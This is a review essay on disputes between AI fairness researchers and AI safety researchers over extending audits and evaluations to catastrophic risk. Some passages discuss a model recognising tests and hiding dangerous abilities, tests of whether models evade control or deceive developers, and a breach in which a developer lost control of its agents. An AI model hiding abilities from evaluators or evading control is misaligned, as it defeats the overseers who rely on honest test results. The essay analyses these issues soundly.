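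Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity of her account is an advantage because it encourages detailed monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. But she doesn't explain how these bodies would recognise a dangerous threshold. Financial regulators had plenty of data before 2008, and most of them didn't foresee the crisis.

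Parts of the chain are easier to measure. An auditor could estimate how strongly errors overlap without predicting what they might lead to. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. They admit that many of the systems they want to measure have no outside reference point. Laws can also become more complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

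Such indicators would be more convincing if researchers said in advance what would count against the theory. For instance, if AI systems did most of the paid work in a democracy for twenty years and its government still responded to voters as well as before, the claim that states serve people largely because they need people's work would look much weaker.

### Whether societies would adapt

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would restrain it. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

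This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance directly. They expect resistance to be difficult because companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. But neither paper explains in much detail when resistance would succeed, and a forecast that everything gets worse depends heavily on that.

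Recent experience suggests that societies respond faster to dangers that are easy to notice. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face breach, while New York City's law on hiring software drew hardly any complaints. A rejected applicant may never learn that a program made a mistake, let alone that nine other employers repeated it. Many of the harms in an accumulative catastrophe would probably be hard to notice too.

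Adaptation can also be violent or badly aimed. Jedlička argues only that resistance would make the future less predictable, not that it would make it safe. In his view, the *expectation* of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it. He calls this a "social singularity". If ordinary harms had already weakened institutions, this disruption might be the shock that Kasirzadeh describes.

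### If every harm counts

The accumulative hypothesis could also broaden the idea of catastrophic risk until it covers nearly everything. Kasirzadeh hopes the hypothesis will help to unite the priorities of the AI safety and FAccT communities, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 59 papers that seriously attempt to do this. But if every biased program is a step towards catastrophe, calling something a catastrophic risk no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. A company could also describe its routine bias tests as work on existential risk.

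Kasirzadeh tries to prevent this by limiting her hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks, and says that not all social harms have existential implications. But she doesn't settle where the threshold should be. We could reasonably require anyone who calls an ordinary harm a catastrophic risk to say which institution it weakens and which shock would become harder to survive as a result.

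The risk model shared by ten banks would meet this requirement, since a single error could bring down enough of them to cause a financial crisis. The smile detector that makes more mistakes on older men would not meet it, but its developer should still fix the detector because it treats those men unfairly.

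## Whether the tools should be extended at all

A developer can fix the smile detector without holding any view on catastrophic risk. Extending the tools to catastrophic risk takes researchers' time, public money and political attention, and some people think spending them this way is a mistake. Others share the aim but doubt the tools are strong enough, or think people are testing the wrong thing.

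### Extending the tools

Chan, Salganik and 20 colleagues (2023) made the case for extension at the FAccT conference, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. Fairness researchers had been urging one another to anticipate harms instead of only reacting to them. Chan and colleagues argued that this should include harms from systems that need less and less human direction.

In their terms, a system is more agentic the more it works out for itself how to reach a goal, acts without a person in between, behaves as if it pursues a measurable objective, and plans ahead. A program that ranks CVs has little agency in this sense, while one that was told only to fill a vacancy and then advertised the job, interviewed people and made an offer would have much more.

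Many of the harms they expect were already familiar at FAccT. They cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, although no single tenant's rent would have looked like a disaster. More agentic systems could take over larger decisions, such as tax policy. People might then lose control of those decisions altogether, or control might pass to the few who build and own the systems.

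One objection is that calling software an agent excuses the people who made it. Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also deny that preparing for software agents means accepting them as inevitable. A researcher can campaign to ban a use of AI while working to limit the damage in case the campaign fails.

They were fairly cautious about the tools. Datasheets and model cards can reveal gaps in accountability before anyone has settled on a use for a system. But auditors usually examine systems already in use, so a thorough audit before wide release is difficult, and finding no harm in a small study or simulation doesn't show that a system is safe. They also suggested a much blunter measure, a ban on systems above some level of agency in sectors such as energy, finance and the military.

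Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add a practical reason to study both kinds of harm together, which is that a safeguard against one harm can cause another. They cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language in models had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups, a side effect that testing only for toxicity would have missed.

### Refusing the priority

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The research it cited included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google. Within days, Gebru and her co-authors objected in a statement posted by DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded.

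They complained that the letter ignored harms that were already happening, such as exploitation of workers, theft of data and concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust AI systems too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

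Gebru and Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argued that the goal of building artificial general intelligence grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability. Another of their arguments bears directly on the tools. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task against that task's requirements, but they can't do this for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urged researchers to work on defined tasks. Dobbe made much the same complaint about "safe general-purpose AI".

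AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the group takes long-term risks seriously. They object to longtermism, which they describe as the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives on average. It would therefore outrank a health programme certain to save 50,000 people this year, even though nobody could tell whether the chance had changed at all. Müller and Spielkamp think people who reason this way present guesses as measurements and leave no room for human rights, which they don't believe can simply be outweighed.

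They also argue that warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies, because profits are safe unless AI escapes control, and then profits would no longer matter. This argument leaves out failures of control that fall well short of extinction. For example, OpenAI could lose money in California's suit over the Hugging Face breach because it lost control of its agents.

None of these critics rejects the tools themselves. AlgorithmWatch develops impact assessments for fundamental rights. The statement on DAIR's website called for regulation requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Architecture is one of the few subjects that Anthropic generally keeps from METR's embedded evaluators, so such a law would also help people looking for catastrophic risks.

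### When a test gives false comfort

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe are also sceptical of the tools. Barnett and Thiergart wrote *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for decades. They accept that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities by showing which tasks it can complete, but not an upper bound, because a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right method.

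Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that good testers would find it 80% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 5%. But if the model can recognise the test and hide the ability, so that the testers would find it only 30% of the time, the same result lowers that chance only to about 15%. The test is informative either way, but the expert can't tell from its result which figure to believe.

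Barnett and Thiergart also argue that evaluations can't reliably forecast what future models will do or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They conclude that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way of ensuring safety. They make the strong claim that these limits are insurmountable within the current paradigm. Access to a model's internal activity and to earlier checkpoints may ease some of these limits, though nobody has shown that it removes them.

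*Declare and Justify* (2024) responds to a similar worry by proposing that developers be required to list and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, including those about future models, and to stop development if they can't. The six premises behind the 300 refusals are assumptions of this kind. Applied strictly, the rule might halt most frontier development, because developers can't yet show that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. People would disagree about whether that is a fatal objection to the rule or the main reason to adopt it.

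Assessments can give false comfort. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case before it crashed, and many mortgage securities had a top rating shortly before they failed. These examples show the danger of assessments that nobody checks properly, but they don't show that the crew or the investors would have been safer without any assessment.

### Safety outside the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that testers concentrate too much on the model. A phishing email might just remind the recipient of a deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To prevent a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to prevent it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary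 questions about biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attacks arrive. Email scanners, for instance, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would also measure a model's *marginal* risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technology. The trial with 153 novices did roughly this by giving the comparison group internet access.

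They would still have testers attack models, but mainly to learn early what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to do it well. A developer that finds its model answering a dangerous question can train it to refuse, but if it finds that the model makes an excellent hacking tool, there may be no fix. It would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway, so it is better off not finding out.

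*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional engineering approach of assessing a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads. Tests of whether a model could evade control or explain how to make a bomb are "upstream". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares a narrow focus on models with the response to Hurricane Katrina. New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Strengthening one part of a system may do little to prevent a harm that several parts cause together.

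Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. The Hugging Face breach supports this reply because its causes lay partly in how OpenAI had trained the agents and partly outside the model. Safeguards in a finished product would also have come too late.

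One big advantage of downstream defences is that people can support them without agreeing about AI. A reader of the essay pointed out that better ventilation and pandemic preparedness are worthwhile because of existing viruses, and would also help against a pathogen made with an AI model. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, such defences impose a large cost on the rest of society, while developers keep the profits.

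### How likely a catastrophe is

Much of this dispute depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand should expect, on average, eight million deaths among people alive today, while someone who puts it at one in ten million should expect 800. The case for giving catastrophe priority can therefore be made without counting trillions of future people, but it still requires an estimate of the probability, and nobody has a reliable one. Müller and Spielkamp point out that surveys of AI experts collect personal judgements, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin repeatedly. However, a lack of data is no reason to assume that the chance is tiny.

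Some evidence has changed since 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention ethics papers that dismissed fears of losing control because real AI systems often didn't work well enough. That argument became much weaker after the Hugging Face breach. But the breach killed nobody, and it provides little evidence about extinction.

People who agree about testing can also disagree about the odds of catastrophe. Gebru and Torres, like Barnett and Thiergart, doubt that anyone can adequately test a very general system. But the critics at DAIR regard superintelligence as a fantasy that hides what companies are doing now, while people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fear that companies will succeed in building it. A law that kept untestable systems off the market might satisfy both groups, though for nearly opposite reasons.

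### Whether one worry crowds out another

If attention is scarce, talk of extinction might make people care less about bias or unemployment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people from the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

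The participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result by treating it as proof that the claim "simply is not true".

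People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but regulators have limited money and staff. If a regulator with ten inspectors sends six to frontier companies, it has four left to inspect hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Participants also read only a few headlines, which is different from seeing years of news coverage. Hoes's own claim was more careful than the blog post's. She said in a University of Zurich press release only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

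A better test would involve real trade-offs. Researchers could ask officials to divide a fixed budget after reading about one risk or the other, or check whether funding for fairness research fell as funding for safety research rose. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. This shows that safety research has a rich supporter, but it doesn't show that fairness research lost anything, because a donor worried about extinction might otherwise have spent the money on preventing pandemics.

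The European code of practice is a more telling but ambiguous example. Its list of compulsory risks leaves out fundamental rights, so developers have to judge whether risks to those rights need the same treatment. But the AI Act deals with discrimination in other provisions, so the omission may reflect a division of labour.

Campaigners who worry about extinction may still have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, so they have an interest in what persuades the public, but the result fits what participants in the larger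 experiments said worried them most.

### Two literatures that seldom meet

If fairness and safety researchers were fighting over attention, we might expect their papers to be full of arguments with each other. Mostly, they ignore each other, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in their collection of 3,555 papers. Their language model scored all but 19 of these from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field, and again on how far they combined the two fields' concerns. The 95.4% that counted as disengaged had low scores on both. The other 163 divide as follows:

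| What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 24 | 48 |
| Takes on the other field's positions and connects the two ("critical bridging") | 21 | 38 |
| Takes on the other field in order to reject its approach | 26 | 6 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright. This fits with many ethics researchers' view that their field is losing influence to safety, but it could also mean that safety researchers pay too little attention to ethics research to reject its approach.

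The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because the researchers at first agreed only weakly with the model. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers revised their judgements, so the later figures partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were.

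They also checked every paper the model first marked as engaged, but only 100 of those it marked as disengaged. Even if all 100 were correct, the rule of three would allow an error rate of up to 3% among the rest, or about 100 more engaged papers. The total of 59 bridging papers could therefore be much too low, although more than nine in ten papers would still be disengaged. The scores also don't measure intentions, so they can't show whether disengagement is the deliberate refusal that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe. For example, someone writing about robots and noisy sensors may have no reason to mention hiring.

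Roytburg and Miller (2025) found a similar division in co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure would have been roughly half if authors who work in only one field had chosen one another at random. Five percent of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the fields. When the researchers removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 89.7%.

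Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors by keywords and found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. A single keyword was enough to count, so this may not mean much, but the fields seem to share more vocabulary than co-authors. Some separation between specialities is also normal. Still, the two studies used different papers and methods, so the gap between the fields is unlikely to come from one team's choices.

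Most of the few papers that do engage discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs, which matters for the tools. In the collection by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, this is true of 53 of the 71 engaged ethics papers and 70 of the 92 engaged safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that both fields question what evaluations can establish. One ethics paper they quote says that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be detecting the word "not" or something similar. A second language model classified the papers, and nobody compared its classifications with an independent judgement. The counts also include papers that mainly recommend evaluations, so fewer than three quarters may be sceptical of them.

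Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI*. Interviewees from both technical and social backgrounds complained that computational tests often lack construct validity. An obvious remedy is to study human participants, as the biology trial with novices did, but the technical researchers tended to value such studies less. Bo and colleagues found most of these researchers through a conference that brings the two fields together, so researchers in general may be less willing to work across them.

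Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers addressing whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together. The ten employers who use the same model are an example of this problem, which seems to need both fairness researchers, who know about hiring, and safety researchers, who know about correlated failures.

### Who gains authority

People who decide which risks to test for gain influence over AI companies and the law. So far, most of the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo, have come from the AI safety community. They are probably the right people to test whether a model deceives its developers. But nobody chose them to speak for job applicants or the workers who label data, and a fairness researcher might reasonably fear that extending the tools to catastrophic risk will give the AI safety community control over them.

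Funding adds to the suspicion. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that, until recently, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them give priority to existential risk. Chan, who argued for extension at FAccT, acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy, which has roots in effective altruism. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but researchers in AI accountability have taught people to ask who pays for an audit, so they can hardly object to questions about who funds research.

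The proposals also differ on who should be in charge. Chan and colleagues mention a public agency that would approve algorithms before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. *Declare and Justify* would have regulators require developers to defend their assumptions. The Knight Institute's essay argues that companies lack the independence and much of the expertise to manage risks alone, and that governments should bring in outsiders who understand how the harm happens. The critics at DAIR want companies to answer to regulation that protects people's rights, and want the people most affected to have a say. These ideas could be combined, but someone would still have to decide which harms to examine when there isn't time for all of them.

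The researchers who take part may end up making that decision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the two fields discuss public oversight with enforceable powers, including audits and incident reports, compared with 1 of the 21 bridging ethics papers. Seven of the 26 ethics papers that reject the safety field's approach also discuss it. The numbers are small, but it is odd that safety researchers are now writing about subjects on which FAccT researchers have far more experience. A fairness researcher who refuses to work on frontier audits avoids lending her reputation to a company or cause she distrusts, but she also gives up the chance to insist that the auditors test for discrimination and talk to the people the system affects.
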